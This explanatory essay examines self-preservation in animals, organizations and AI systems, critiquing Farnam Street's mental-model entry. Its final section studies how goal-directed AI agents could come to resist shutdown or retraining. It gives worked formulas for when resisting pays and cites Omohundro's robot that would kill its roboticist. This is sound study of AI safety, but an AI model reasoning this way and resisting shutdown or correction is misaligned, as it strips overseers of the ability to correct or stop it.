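# Self-preservation as a mental model, in organisms, organizations and AI systems

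## What does Farnam Street mean by self-preservation?

Self-preservation is behaviour that keeps an organism, organization or machine in existence, whatever causes that behaviour. In animals, much of it comes from survival instincts, which evolved by natural selection and require no reasoning about goals. A rabbit bolts from a moving shadow without considering what it would lose by dying. Management writers also apply the term to organizations that outlive their purpose, and AI researchers apply it to machines that might stop people from switching them off, because a machine that is off cannot finish its task.

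The website Farnam Street presents self-preservation as a mental model, a simplified account of how something works that helps in thinking about other cases. The hope is that someone who understands why a gazelle runs from a lion will also see why a colleague defends a failing project.

### The site and the book

Shane Parrish started Farnam Street as a personal blog about decision-making. Its best-known page, *Mental Models*, lists about a hundred models under headings that range from physics to military strategy. The approach owes a lot to the investor Charlie Munger, Warren Buffett's partner at Berkshire Hathaway, who urged people to learn the big ideas of every major discipline. In a passage quoted on the site, Munger asks for a mind that can "jump the jurisdictional boundaries". One of the first models on the list is a warning that the map is not the territory, meaning that a model leaves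 things out and people get into trouble when they forget it.

The list grew into a series of four books. Parrish and Rhiannon Beaubien, the site's content strategist, wrote Volume 2, which covers physics, chemistry and biology. Both had worked in Canadian intelligence, according to Shortform's guide to *The Great Mental Models Vol. 2*.

Goodreads dates the first edition of *The Great Mental Models Volume 2* (Beaubien and Parrish, 2020) to 1 December 2019, while a bookseller's listing gives 4 March 2020. The oldest of the reader reviews that Goodreads shows first is from late April 2020, which fits the March date better but doesn't settle it. The revised edition (Parrish and Beaubien, 2024) came out on 15 October 2024. The publisher's American page credits that edition to Parrish (2024) alone and lists it at 400 pages.

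Farnam Street says on its page for the series *The Great Mental Models* that the new edition has "materially revised" content and a new conclusion for every model, so notes that readers took in 2020 may not match the book now on sale. The short entries on the website probably come from those conclusions. The entry on leverage mentions "the West Virginia mine owners" without introducing them, and one reader's notes on the book's leverage chapter discuss West Virginia coal towns. If the entries do come from the conclusions, the one on self-preservation is the authors' own summary of their chapter, though it is still the site's text and much shorter than a chapter.

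### The entry, claim by claim

Farnam Street describes self-preservation as a core instinct that drives all living things to protect their own existence, and calls it "the only rule" in the game of life. Its examples are a gazelle running from a lion, tree roots seeking water, and bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics.

Only the gazelle is a clear case of instinct in the ordinary sense, because its nervous system detects the lion and makes it run. A root has no nervous system; it bends towards moisture because its cells grow faster on the drier side. That still counts as self-preservation if the term covers anything that keeps an organism alive, without implying fear or desire. Antibiotic resistance doesn't count even under that definition, because individual bacteria don't evolve.

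Farnam Street writes that self-preservation in humans also covers psychological well-being, social status and the sense of identity, so anything that threatens how people see themselves becomes a threat. This part of the entry is the most relevant to most readers, since few of them face predators, but it is also the least supported. The entry contains no evidence that the same drive makes people flee a predator and bristle at criticism, and protecting one's status can conflict with staying alive. Men used to fight duels over insults, for example, risking their lives to protect their reputations. If defending one's status counts as self-preservation, then so does risking death for it, and the model no longer predicts whether a person will protect their life or their status.

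In the rest of the entry, Farnam Street warns that people who concentrate on avoiding threats miss opportunities, that unchecked self-preservation can end in stagnation, and that taking no risks is often the biggest risk. It advises readers to protect what is essential, let go of "what no longer serves us", and listen to their cautious instincts, but not only to those.

The chapter on reciprocity, rather than this one, contains a decent argument for the stagnation warning. According to notes from it that a reader named Urim Shuku posted on Goodreads, organisms that treat threats as more urgent than opportunities are more likely to survive and reproduce. A gazelle that runs from ten false alarms loses some grazing time, but ignoring one real lion can get it killed. An instinct that works well in those conditions will therefore go off far too often. This does little harm on the savannah, but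 it is a serious problem for somebody whose worst likely outcome is an awkward meeting.

The advice to protect the essential is harder to use, because Farnam Street offers no test for what is essential. Someone defending a job, a habit or a self-image will usually feel that it is essential. Vitalijus Sostak, another Goodreads reviewer, made the same complaint about the whole book, saying that the models are mostly familiar and that it is unclear what to do with them. That is a minority view on the site, where about four-fifths of ratings are four or five stars.

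### Territory, and what readers report of the printed chapter

The printed chapter covers territorial behaviour, which the web entry leaves out. Rishabh Srivastava, a company founder who disliked the book, published his highlights from the first edition. According to his notes on *The Great Mental Models Vol 2 by Shane Parrish* (Srivastava, 2020), every organism has to secure the resources it needs to survive, and does so through territorial behaviour. This behaviour generally stops over time where resources are abundant, and is likely to become more aggressive as they get scarcer. Srivastava warns that his notes may contain errors, but a second reader, Daniel Ottenwalder, also recorded a link between territory and the protection of resources.

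As a rule of thumb, this is about half right. Since the 1960s, when the ornithologist Jerram Brown set out the economics of territorial defence, biologists have expected animals to defend an area only when the benefits outweigh the energy, time and risk of injury involved. Abundance removes the reason to fight, as described in the chapter. But extreme scarcity can remove it too, because a patch with almost nothing in it isn't worth the effort, and an animal may do better to wander. Aggression would then rise as resources become scarcer and fall again when they nearly run out.

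Territorial aggression rarely kills, EBSCO notes in its overview of the subject, because animals tend to avoid fights that could injure them. That restraint fits a survival instinct. But the aggression often peaks in the breeding season, which suggests that something besides survival is involved. An animal that cared only about its own survival would have no particular reason to pick fights when it has a mate or young.

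Beaubien and Parrish seem to have noticed the difficulty. Ottenwalder's notes on the chapter include the remark that people sometimes sacrifice themselves for the group or for future children, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that staying alive is the only rule. Shuku's notes quote, without attribution, someone who refused to give in to fear because that would mean "killing my soul to save my body". Like the duellists, the speaker puts identity ahead of bodily survival.

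### Cleopatra and the stress response

Farnam Street's undated article *Cleopatra and Self-Preservation* takes its biology from John Medina's *Brain Rules* and its history from Stacy Schiff's biography of Cleopatra. Its argument starts with the stress response, the fast bodily reaction that makes an animal fight, flee or freeze. This response needs no conscious thought and works very well against dangers that last seconds. But modern worries about money or work last for months, and stress hormones that stay in the body that long do damage. So the response has to be able to switch off, and slower, strategic thinking has to take over.

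Farnam Street presents Cleopatra as a model of someone who managed this. Members of her family had long murdered one another, and in 48 BC, at twenty-one, she was in exile in the desert, raising an army of mercenaries against the brother who had taken her throne. She won it back, but the site stresses what she did afterwards. She could not decide when Rome would interfere in Egypt, so she worked on what she could control. She learned Egyptian, reportedly the first of her Greek-speaking dynasty to do so, and built up support at home to avoid facing enemies on two fronts. After failing to back Mark Antony in the struggle for Rome, she won him over with a spectacularly staged arrival.

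Cleopatra's story is a good one, but it's weak evidence that strategy beats panic in general. She is a single example, chosen because she lasted, and plenty of careful planners among the Ptolemies came to a bad end. Farnam Street also wrongly credits her with the longest reign of her dynasty, about two decades, when Ptolemy II ruled for nearly twice as long.

The part about the stress response holds up better, but it reveals an ambiguity in the term. Farnam Street uses "self-preservation" both for instinct, such as freezing at a noise, and for planning to survive as a means to a goal, such as learning a language to keep a throne. The two can lead to the same behaviour, but the second requires a person who knows what she wants and sees that she must stay alive and in power to get it.

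### Is staying alive the only rule?

The Cleopatra article also contradicts the web entry about the purpose of self-preservation. Farnam Street treats staying alive as the only rule in the entry, but in the article it follows Medina and describes a desire to live until we can pass on our genes. On this view, survival matters because animals must be alive to reproduce, and reproduction should take priority when the two conflict.

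Pacific salmon are the standard test case. Sockeye, chinook and their close relatives hatch in rivers, grow up at sea and return to fresh water to spawn. On the way back they stop eating and burn their own muscle for fuel. Their stress hormones climb and stay high, their immune defences fail, and they die within days or weeks of spawning. Their death is tied to breeding rather than simple wear. When biologists castrated young kokanee, a lake-dwelling form of sockeye, the fish lived well past the age at which others spawn and die.

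Dying after spawning makes sense because natural selection favours leaving more descendants, even when that shortens an animal's life. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a female salmon that holds back enough energy to survive lays 3,000 eggs and has a 5 per cent chance of making the journey again and laying 3,000 more. She lays 3,150 eggs on average. A female that spends all her energy on the first attempt lays 3,500 and then dies. If the eggs do equally well, genes for holding nothing back will spread. Some Atlantic salmon survive to spawn again, so not all salmon have to die after spawning.

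Honeybee workers are a harder case because most never breed. A worker's barbed sting catches in the skin of a mammal. When she pulls away, the sting tears out of her body along with the venom sac, and she dies. Her death can protect the hive, but a worker that never breeds has no offspring to inherit her willingness to sting.

The answer lies in her relatives. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene for a costly act can spread when

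rB > C

Here C is the number of offspring the actor loses by the act, B is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related. For a worker defending the hive, the main recipient is the queen, usually her mother, and r is one half. Workers rarely breed, so C is close to zero and even a small gain to the queen satisfies the inequality. The queen and her sons carry and pass on copies of the genes that make workers sting.

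The Cleopatra article is therefore closer to the truth than the web entry, provided "pass our genes onto the next generation" is read broadly enough to include copies of the genes passed on through a mother or sister as well as through one's own young. An animal that dies young usually leaves fewer copies, so nearly every animal behaves as if staying alive were the rule. The exceptions occur when an animal's death leads to more copies of its genes being passed on.

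The bacteria example is wrong in another way. When a strain "evolves resistance", some of its cells were usually resistant already, rather than developing a defence in response to the drug. Joshua and Esther Lederberg demonstrated this in 1952. They grew colonies of the gut bacterium *E. coli* on a plate with no antibiotic, pressed a piece of velvet onto it, and used the velvet to stamp the same pattern of colonies onto plates containing streptomycin. The few survivors appeared in matching positions on different plates. The Lederbergs returned to those positions on the drug-free plate and, by repeating the procedure, isolated resistant bacteria whose ancestors had never been exposed to the drug.

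Suppose a flask holds a billion bacteria, ten of which carry a mutation that makes the drug harmless to them. The drug kills the others. If the ten and their descendants divide every half hour, they need about 27 doublings, or a little under fourteen hours, to reach a billion again. Nearly all the original cells are dead and the ten survivors haven't changed, although the population now looks as if it has learned to defend itself. Bacteria can also pick up resistance genes from one another, and the drug likewise kills those that lack the genes.

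Farnam Street describes this correctly a few entries earlier on the same page, where it defines natural selection as the process by which useful traits become more common in successive generations of a population. In a separate piece on chain letters, it also quotes the point that replicating things have no conscious interest in being copied. A bacterium can protect itself in a narrower sense, because some cells respond to an antibiotic by making more of the molecular pumps that expel it, and this would have been a better example to put beside the gazelle.

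## Do organizations try to preserve themselves, and does the idea help managers?

Farnam Street's online entry on self-preservation doesn't mention companies. Readers' notes on the printed chapter cover territory and self-sacrifice, but the book may still include a business example. The closest passage on the website is under another model, the Red Queen effect, named after a character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Biologists use the term for species that must keep adapting because their predators, parasites and competitors do. Farnam Street applies it to business, arguing that people who gain an advantage want to hold on to it "at all costs", so they adapt more slowly and their rivals catch up. In its entry on inertia, Farnam Street adds that size, complexity and "entrenched interests" make successful companies resist change.

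In both entries, only people want anything. A company has no nervous system and feels no fear, so if companies tend to preserve themselves, the cause must be something other than a survival instinct.

### Why organizations keep going

The simplest explanation for why organizations try to preserve themselves is that their members are protecting themselves. When an organization closes, its staff lose their salaries and its leaders lose their standing, so they have good reason to find it new work. In *The Paradox of Self-Preservation*, Stewart describes a software company that openly ranked good software above profit. Its unwritten first priority was to keep the business going, because the staff assumed that working anywhere else would be worse. Stewart thinks this made the company slow and averse to risk. This is one former employee's opinion, but it illustrates how staff may keep a company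 going for their own sake. Members' interests can also harm the organization. For example, managers who expect a buyer to replace them sometimes fight a takeover that would pay the shareholders well.

Goal displacement goes further than protecting one's job, because keeping the organization going replaces its founding purpose. *Oligarchy*, by the sociologist Michels, starts from the premise that a class with common demands can press them only through an organization. Michels had watched the German Social Democrats build a large party with salaried officials, newspapers and funds before the First World War. He argued that the leaders grew cautious because bold action against the state could cost them all of this, and that the organization had turned from a means into an end. Someone who spends twenty years building a party can sincerely come to believe that whatever protects the party helps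 the workers.

Selection could also make organizations resist change, even if nobody inside them cared about survival. In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that customers, investors and regulators favour organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. Doing both requires stable routines, which are hard to change. Organizations without such routines tend to fail early, so most of those that remain are rigid, much as most of the bacteria that survive an antibiotic are resistant. An observer could easily mistake this rigidity for an effort to survive.

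Hannan and Freeman also expected change itself to be dangerous, because a reorganized company has to learn new routines and for a while is as fragile as a new one. Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett tested this in 1993 using records of 1,011 Finnish newspapers published between 1771 and 1963. When a newspaper changed its content or how often it came out, its risk of closing jumped, then fell over time. This complicates Farnam Street's warning that standing still is the quickest path to extinction, since a newspaper that changed every year would never have got past the dangerous period. Inertia is also useful day to day. Belshaw's *Why some organisations learn to be less wrong (and others don't)* gives the example of a school, where a shared idea of what a lesson looks like lets teachers work together but also makes it hard for them to rethink teaching.

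### The polio foundation after the vaccine

President Franklin Roosevelt, whom polio had left unable to walk unaided, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight the disease. By the early 1950s it had 3,100 local chapters, where volunteers did nearly all the work. The foundation gave a research grant to Jonas Salk, whose vaccine was tested in a trial with 1.8 million schoolchildren in 1954. The US government licensed the vaccine on 12 April 1955, and new cases soon fell from tens of thousands a year to a handful.

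The foundation had nearly finished its job, but it didn't close. On 22 July 1958 its president, Basil O'Connor, announced that it would work to prevent birth defects. It still exists as the March of Dimes, a charity for the health of mothers and babies.

Some of this looks like an organization in search of a purpose. Donations for polio were shrinking, and the choice of a new cause was fairly open. In April 1955 O'Connor had told reporters that the foundation was considering mental health. The March of Dimes writes in its own history that the foundation used opinion polls to help choose the cause, and that O'Connor had been preparing the move for five years, which means he began before the vaccine trial.

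David Sills, a sociologist at Columbia University, studied the volunteers while the foundation's future was still undecided and published *The Volunteers* in 1957. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes the problem as what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once they have done the job. Sills thought an organization in this position could go through a succession of goals, taking up a new public purpose because it had achieved the old one. This describes the polio foundation more fairly than goal displacement does. Nobody neglected polio to keep the chapters open. A national network of volunteers takes years to build, so dissolving it would have wasted something useful. Virginia Apgar, the doctor who devised the standard health score for newborns, joined the foundation in 1959 and ran a campaign for immunization against rubella, which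 can cause birth defects.

An organization that tries to preserve itself can still decline, though. The Townsend movement, which campaigned for old-age pensions in the United States in the 1930s, lost much of its cause as Social Security grew. The sociologist Sheldon Messinger reported in 1955 that its remaining clubs had turned to social evenings and selling health products, but members still drifted away. Goal displacement may even speed up the decline. In *Voluntary Associations*, Huffman (1976) surveyed the membership of a Dallas charity for people with intellectual disabilities to see whether goal displacement, among other things, was associated with members leaving, and her findings supported Sills's explanation of why they leave. She studied only one charity, but if the pattern is general, an organization that puts its own survival first will lose some of the members it needs to survive.

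### Intel gives up memory chips

Intel survived by dropping the product that had made its name, DRAMs, the memory chips that hold a computer's working data. *Intel Corporation (C) Strategy for the 1990's* (Burgelman, 1991), a Stanford business school teaching case, describes Intel as having long seen itself as "the DRAM company". According to Rumelt, in *Intel's Fall From Grace*, Intel had more than 80 per cent of the market in the 1970s, but Japanese manufacturers then sold high-quality chips for less, and by 1984 Intel's share was 2 or 3 per cent.

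In November 1984 Intel's leaders, Gordon Moore and Andrew Grove, decided not to put a newly designed DRAM into production, and a year later they announced Intel's exit from the DRAM market. *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019) reports that Intel closed eight factories and laid off nearly 5,000 workers, more than a fifth of its staff. Intel lost $173 million in 1986 according to Rumelt, or $200 million according to Lécuyer. By 1992 it was the biggest chip maker in the world, largely because of its microprocessors.

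Burgelman argued in a 1994 study that Intel's middle managers had in effect decided to leave memory chips before Moore and Grove did. In 1983 and 1984 they followed a rule about profit and gave scarce factory capacity to microprocessors, which earned more per silicon wafer. This was moving Intel out of memory chips while they were still central to its official strategy, and top management endorsed the result afterwards. Grove put more weight on a conversation with Moore in mid-1985. He asked what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them both out. Moore answered that the newcomer would get out of memory chips, and Grove asked why they shouldn't do it themselves.

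By 1984 DRAMs brought in only 5 per cent of Intel's sales, and at a loss, so the company gave up mostly an identity when it stopped making them. Its heaviest losses came from another kind of memory chip, the EPROM, after Japanese firms cut the price by 90 per cent in nine months. Lécuyer shows that Intel's recovery took much more than letting go of DRAMs. The company also filed a trade complaint against Japanese manufacturers, sued NEC for copying its microprocessor code, refused to let other firms make its new 386 processor, and rebuilt its manufacturing. In the 1970s often only 10 to 20 per cent of the chips it made worked. By mid-1984 about half did, compared with around 90 per cent at the Japanese plants its engineers visited.

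### How firms respond to threats

Intel changed course under threat, but the best-known theory on the subject predicts that threats make organizations more rigid. Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed it in 1981 in a review of research on individuals, groups and organizations, and they applied it to all three. Under threat, people take in less information and rely on what they already know, while control moves towards the top. The organization then puts more effort into what it has always done. This can work against a familiar threat, such as an ordinary recession, but tends to fail against a new one.

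Later tests have supported this theory of threat rigidity only in part. In 1985 Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly put groups of business students through a management simulation and found that threatened groups used less information but did not concentrate control in fewer hands. In a 2005 study of American newspapers, Clark Gilbert found that managers who saw the internet as a serious threat spent heavily on it, contrary to the theory. But they were rigid in how they used the money, reproducing the printed paper on a screen.

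In a 2006 study of Japanese shipbuilders, Pino Audia and Henrich Greve offered a way to reconcile some of these findings. After poor results, small firms became less willing to expand their factories, while large firms did not pull back and sometimes expanded more. A likely reason is that small firms were closer to bankruptcy, so one bad investment could put them out of business.

Intel did some of both in 1985. As the theory predicts, Moore and Grove put a single executive, Craig Barrett, in charge of all manufacturing, and he used his authority to change how the factories worked. Intel told its shareholders that revenue fell 16 per cent that year. The company cut salaries and closed plants, but it raised research spending to $195 million.

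### How long companies last

If companies were good at preserving themselves, one might expect them to last. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, analysed 26,561 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in Compustat, a commercial database, and as dead when it stopped. They found that a company's risk of disappearing in any given year hardly depends on its age. If that risk is λ, the share of companies still alive after t years is

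S(t) = e^(−λt)

and half of them have gone after (ln 2)/λ years. One of their estimates puts λ at 0.058, which gives a half-life of about twelve years, and two other methods give ten or eleven. With a half-life of ten years, 1,000 companies that join the market together shrink to 500 after ten years and 250 after twenty, and those 250 are no safer than newcomers.

The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the Red Queen effect in 1973 to explain a similar pattern. In many groups of fossil organisms, old lineages were about as likely to die out as young ones, and he suggested that this was because their rivals never stopped improving. Companies, however, usually disappear for a different reason. Mergers and acquisitions account for 45 per cent of the deaths that Daepp and colleagues counted, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8 per cent. When one company buys another, the factories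 and many of the staff often carry on, and the former owners may be happy with the sale. A half-life of ten years is therefore weak evidence of how well companies protect themselves.

It does count against the idea that selection steadily removes riskier companies, because the risk would then fall with age. But many weak businesses fail before they reach a stock market, so much of the selection may happen before then. The formula also cannot hold for every kind of business. With λ at 0.1, one would expect none of the world's companies to reach 200 years, even if there were 100 million of them. Yet Kongo Gumi, a Japanese temple builder, lasted from AD 578 until 2006.

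Boston Consulting Group's *Die Another Day* (2015) claims that the lifespan of American public companies nearly halved in three decades. The consultants measured the average age of the companies that died in each five-year period. That average can fall without any company becoming more likely to die, because when many young companies join the stock market, more of the companies that die will be young. The figures also draw on Compustat, which Daepp and colleagues found to contain almost no deaths in its first twenty years. Missing deaths can make the companies of that period look safer than they were.

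### Can managers use it?

Intel's behaviour in 1985 shows the main weakness of self-preservation as a model of business behaviour. Cutting salaries and spending more on research both look like self-preservation, but so would Moore and Grove putting their remaining money into DRAMs to defend the company's identity. As with the duellists, the model fits opposite choices, so a manager can't use it to predict whether a company will be cautious or make bold changes.

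The model is more useful when a manager asks whose survival is at stake and who gains if things continue. Suppose a company is deciding whether to stop a project that is two years late. The people who would lose their jobs or budgets often supply the forecasts, so it makes sense to get a second forecast from someone with nothing to lose. Grove's question about a new chief executive serves a similar purpose. Neither settles the matter, because a project leader with a job to protect may still be right. Asking who benefits only shows where to check the evidence more carefully.

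Stewart goes further and argues that organizations shouldn't outlive their usefulness, and that the harder people try to preserve one, the less likely they are to succeed. But organizations often have a duty to survive because people depend on them. Someone with a pacemaker needs the manufacturer to still be in business if a fault appears, lenders need a working company to repay them, and staff may have moved house for their jobs. Meeting these obligations is part of the organization's purpose, so a manager who is cautious on these people's behalf isn't necessarily putting the organization before its purpose.

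British insolvency law sets one limit on the duty. Directors may have to contribute to the company's debts themselves if they keep it trading after they should have seen that it had no reasonable prospect of avoiding insolvent liquidation. By that stage, continuing to trade usually means spending money that should go to the company's creditors.

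## Why might an AI system preserve itself without a survival instinct?

A computer program with a job to do might protect itself because it couldn't do the job if someone switched it off, even though it has no evolved fear and no salary to lose.

This argument depends on the difference between final and instrumental goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. Passing a driving test is an instrumental goal for most people, who wouldn't take the test if cars drove themselves. An agent here is anything that chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve its goals, so it can "want" something without feeling anything.

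### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute summary he gave in March 2008, contains the main steps of the argument.

Omohundro considers any system that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, however it was built. Such a system has a reason to improve its own software if it can, because a better algorithm improves everything it does afterwards. But a change that corrupted its goal would do equally lasting damage, so the system needs to work out exactly what its goal is before it changes anything.

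Goals can conflict, so a robot that values both chess and checkers needs some way to weigh them. Economists do this with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. For each possible action, an agent that maximizes expected utility multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would come to behave this way, because otherwise they could waste resources or let others exploit them. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep driving from one to the next without ending up anywhere better.

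Suppose a robot's utility function counts only games of chess. The robot would play no more games if someone unplugged it, so it gives that future a very low score and tries to prevent it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that if the robot expected the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it would have a reason to kill the roboticist, since nothing in its utility function counts against murder.

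This last step requires far fewer assumptions than the argument Omohundro builds before it. The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, doubts that optimization must turn agents into maximizers of expected utility. But a robot already has a reason to prevent being unplugged if it prefers more chess to less and understands that unplugging it would end its play. Omohundro's shorter version, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), keeps only this part of the argument. He also applies it there to companies and bacteria, which stretches the idea too far because a bacterium doesn't compare possible futures.

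Omohundro calls self-protection a "drive", by which he means a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. He isn't claiming that the robot feels an urge. He allows for exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off.

One objection is that being unplugged can't matter to a chess program. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) argues that a program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers gave it. This is true of an ordinary chess engine, which searches only legal moves. More computing power lets it search deeper, but no chess move can stop someone from unplugging it. Omohundro's robot is different because it can act in the physical world and its goal concerns games that actually take place. His argument applies only to systems that can represent their own shutdown and act to prevent it.

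### Bostrom's version and its conditions

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) generalized Omohundro's idea. He first argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom thought some behavior would still be predictable, because some instrumental goals would help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. This is called instrumental convergence, and self-preservation is the first example he discusses.

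Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to survive "to some degree" if its final goal extends some way into the future and it can make success more likely by still being around. Other reasons may outweigh this one. Humans usually value survival partly for its own sake. Bostrom points out that designers could build an artificial agent that didn't, and that it would still often have an instrumental reason to survive.

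He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He notes that filing a tax return helps people with very different goals stay out of trouble, although nobody has a drive to file one.

Both versions also assume that the agent's goals would be achieved less well without it. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, an advanced AI will probably be the best entity to achieve its own goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) put the condition more carefully in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible has a strong incentive to preserve itself if it predicts that the universe would contain fewer paperclips without it. That incentive disappears if another machine would make just as many.

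### A worked example

Suppose an agent has one task, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the agent keeps running, it finishes the task with probability 0.9. The effort and risk of resisting shutdown subtract 0.1, so resisting is worth 0.8. If the agent accepts shutdown, a replacement takes over, so accepting is worth the probability that the replacement finishes the task.

With a poor replacement that would succeed with probability 0.2, the agent resists. With a good one that would succeed with probability 0.85, it accepts, even though it would do the job slightly better itself. In general, it resists when

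p − c > q

where p is its own chance of success, c is the cost of resisting and q is the replacement's chance of success. Survival matters here only as far as the agent is hard to replace.

These figures assume that resistance always works. If it works with probability s, and the replacement takes over when it fails, the agent resists when

s(p − q) > c

With the poor replacement, p − q is 0.7, so a one-in-six chance of success is enough to make resistance worthwhile. With the good replacement, p − q is only 0.05, so resistance isn't worthwhile even if it is certain to succeed.

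The replacement's goal matters more than its skill. If a much cleverer system had a different goal, the probability q that it would finish this agent's task might be close to zero. An agent could therefore let a copy of itself take over but resist engineers who wanted to retrain it.

### How this differs from instinct

| | Survival instinct | Instrumental survival |
|---|---|---|
| Where it comes from | Natural selection | The agent's goals and its expectations about the future |
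| What it protects | Mainly the body, and through it copies of genes | Whatever serves the goal: a running program, a copy or the goal itself |
| When it gives way | When another evolved behaviour, such as spawning or defending a hive, overrides it | When the task is finished, a replacement would do as well, or resisting costs too much |
| What would remove it | A change in the animal's nervous system | A change in the agent's goals or situation |

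Fear, pain and the stress response don't carry over from animals to AI systems, because nothing in Omohundro's or Bostrom's argument requires them. The tendency of instinct to persist despite contrary knowledge doesn't carry over either. A person standing on a glass floor high above a street can be terrified while knowing that the glass will hold, whereas an agent with only an instrumental reason to survive loses that reason when it learns that a replacement would achieve its goals just as well.

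Unlike an organism, an AI system need not be attached to one body. Bostrom considers keeping the same final goals "even more fundamental than survival", because software can move to another machine or make exact copies of itself. Omohundro agrees that copies make the loss of any one less serious, but he expects each copy to still protect itself, since it can be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. He also thinks a system facing destruction might let its opponents change its goals if it could keep some of the original ones. The closest parallel in animals is a honeybee worker that dies defending relatives who carry copies of her genes, although she doesn't reason about her genes when she does so.

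Excessive caution carries over from organisms to AI systems, even without fear. Suppose the agent in the worked example can take a precaution that reliably prevents shutdown but lowers its chance of success by 0.01. If the poor replacement would take over, shutdown would cut the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.2, so the precaution is worth taking whenever the risk of shutdown is above about 1.4 per cent. When the risk is near that threshold, the agent would usually be guarding against a shutdown that wasn't coming, like a gazelle running from a false alarm.

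The remedy also depends on the cause of the behaviour. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, the engineer Chin (2026) argues that an inner drive to survive would call for some restraint on the system's internal state. If the behaviour instead comes from the system's goals and circumstances, designers should change those goals, the information the system receives, the actions it can take or its supervision.

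Training might also produce something between a survival instinct and instrumental reasoning. Chin reports that Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems, has suggested that rewarding models for correct answers in mathematics and coding may teach them to get round obstacles. A model with that habit might get round a shutdown without considering what would happen afterwards. Offering the model a competent replacement could help show whether it is acting from habit. An agent that resists shutdown for instrumental reasons should then stop resisting, while one acting from habit might continue.

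### Do random goals favour survival?

Bostrom's thesis is about a wide range of goals, but he doesn't calculate how many of them favour survival. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow tested the idea with decision theory. He imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia and assigned a random score to every way the world could turn out, representing how much Sia desires it. Each score is independent of the others, has the same average, and is equally likely to fall above or below that average by any given amount.

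If Sia's desires are random and she faces a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. This includes the choice between resisting shutdown and accepting it, because her desires are as likely to favour the world in which she is off as the one in which she is on.

With three or more options, Gallow found a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act is an average of the scores of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Averages of many random scores bunch together in the middle, so an act with many possible outcomes is less likely to be the best one available. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of an act's expected utility is

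σ√(ΣP(W)²)

where P(W) is the probability that the act leads to world W, and the sum covers all the worlds. For an act with one certain outcome this is σ, and for an act with four equally likely outcomes it is half of that. The bias can be small. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia's chances of choosing each are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. It doesn't clearly favour survival either, since a powerful and disruptive agent may make the future less predictable by staying in it.

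Gallow found two more biases in decisions that unfold over time. One is that Sia tends to keep her desires as they are. Suppose she can either keep them and later choose between prizes A and B, or change them in a way that guarantees she will choose A. She keeps her desires in two of the three possible results. If the scores of all three come from the same distribution, her favourite will be one of those two about 67% of the time. This could make her resist a shutdown if people wanted to change her desires while she was off.

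Sia also tends to choose acts that lead to more choices later. If she can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, she takes today's only if it is her favourite of the five, which happens one time in five. This tendency doesn't always favour survival, as an example from Gallow shows. Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her but offers the same choice again if she survives. More of her possible plans begin with roulette, so if she picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play. The example is unusual because the safe option leaves her alive with nothing more to decide. Outside such games, an agent usually has more choices if it is still running than if it isn't.

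Tarsney bases a reply on this point. An agent that no longer exists can't affect anything, so it faces a single set of probabilities over how things turn out. If it survives, it could get the same probabilities by doing nothing, and it usually has other options. Survival is therefore never worse, whatever the agent's goals, and for some goals it is better. This makes an agent with random goals more likely than not to choose survival. Gallow's even odds apply to a single choice between acts with fixed consequences, whereas Tarsney treats survival as the start of further choices.

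Tarsney admits that this involves some idealization. The assumption is that an agent can get the same result as being shut down by staying on and doing nothing. This fails if shutting the agent down would cause a replacement to start work, because the replacement never starts while the first agent stays on. Surviving then makes some outcomes possible and rules out others, and Tarsney proves that no general ranking of situations by power can settle every case of this kind.

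Tarsney shows why with a choice that can be illustrated using four outcomes. An agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome should rule it out, which makes success certain instead of giving it five chances in six. An agent that wants only one of the four should raise that outcome's probability, which gives it a half chance of success instead of a third. Nobody can say which option an agent will probably choose without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict more when an agent has a good chance of nearly absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome is useful for almost any goal.

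*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a broader objection to this kind of reasoning, in response to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues: how an agent would behave under most rearrangements of its values is little guide to how it will behave with the values it has. Developers train systems toward particular goals rather than random ones. They train them to finish tasks, which usually requires the system to keep running, so survival should be useful more often than in Gallow's model. But they also train systems to follow instructions, which may include stopping.

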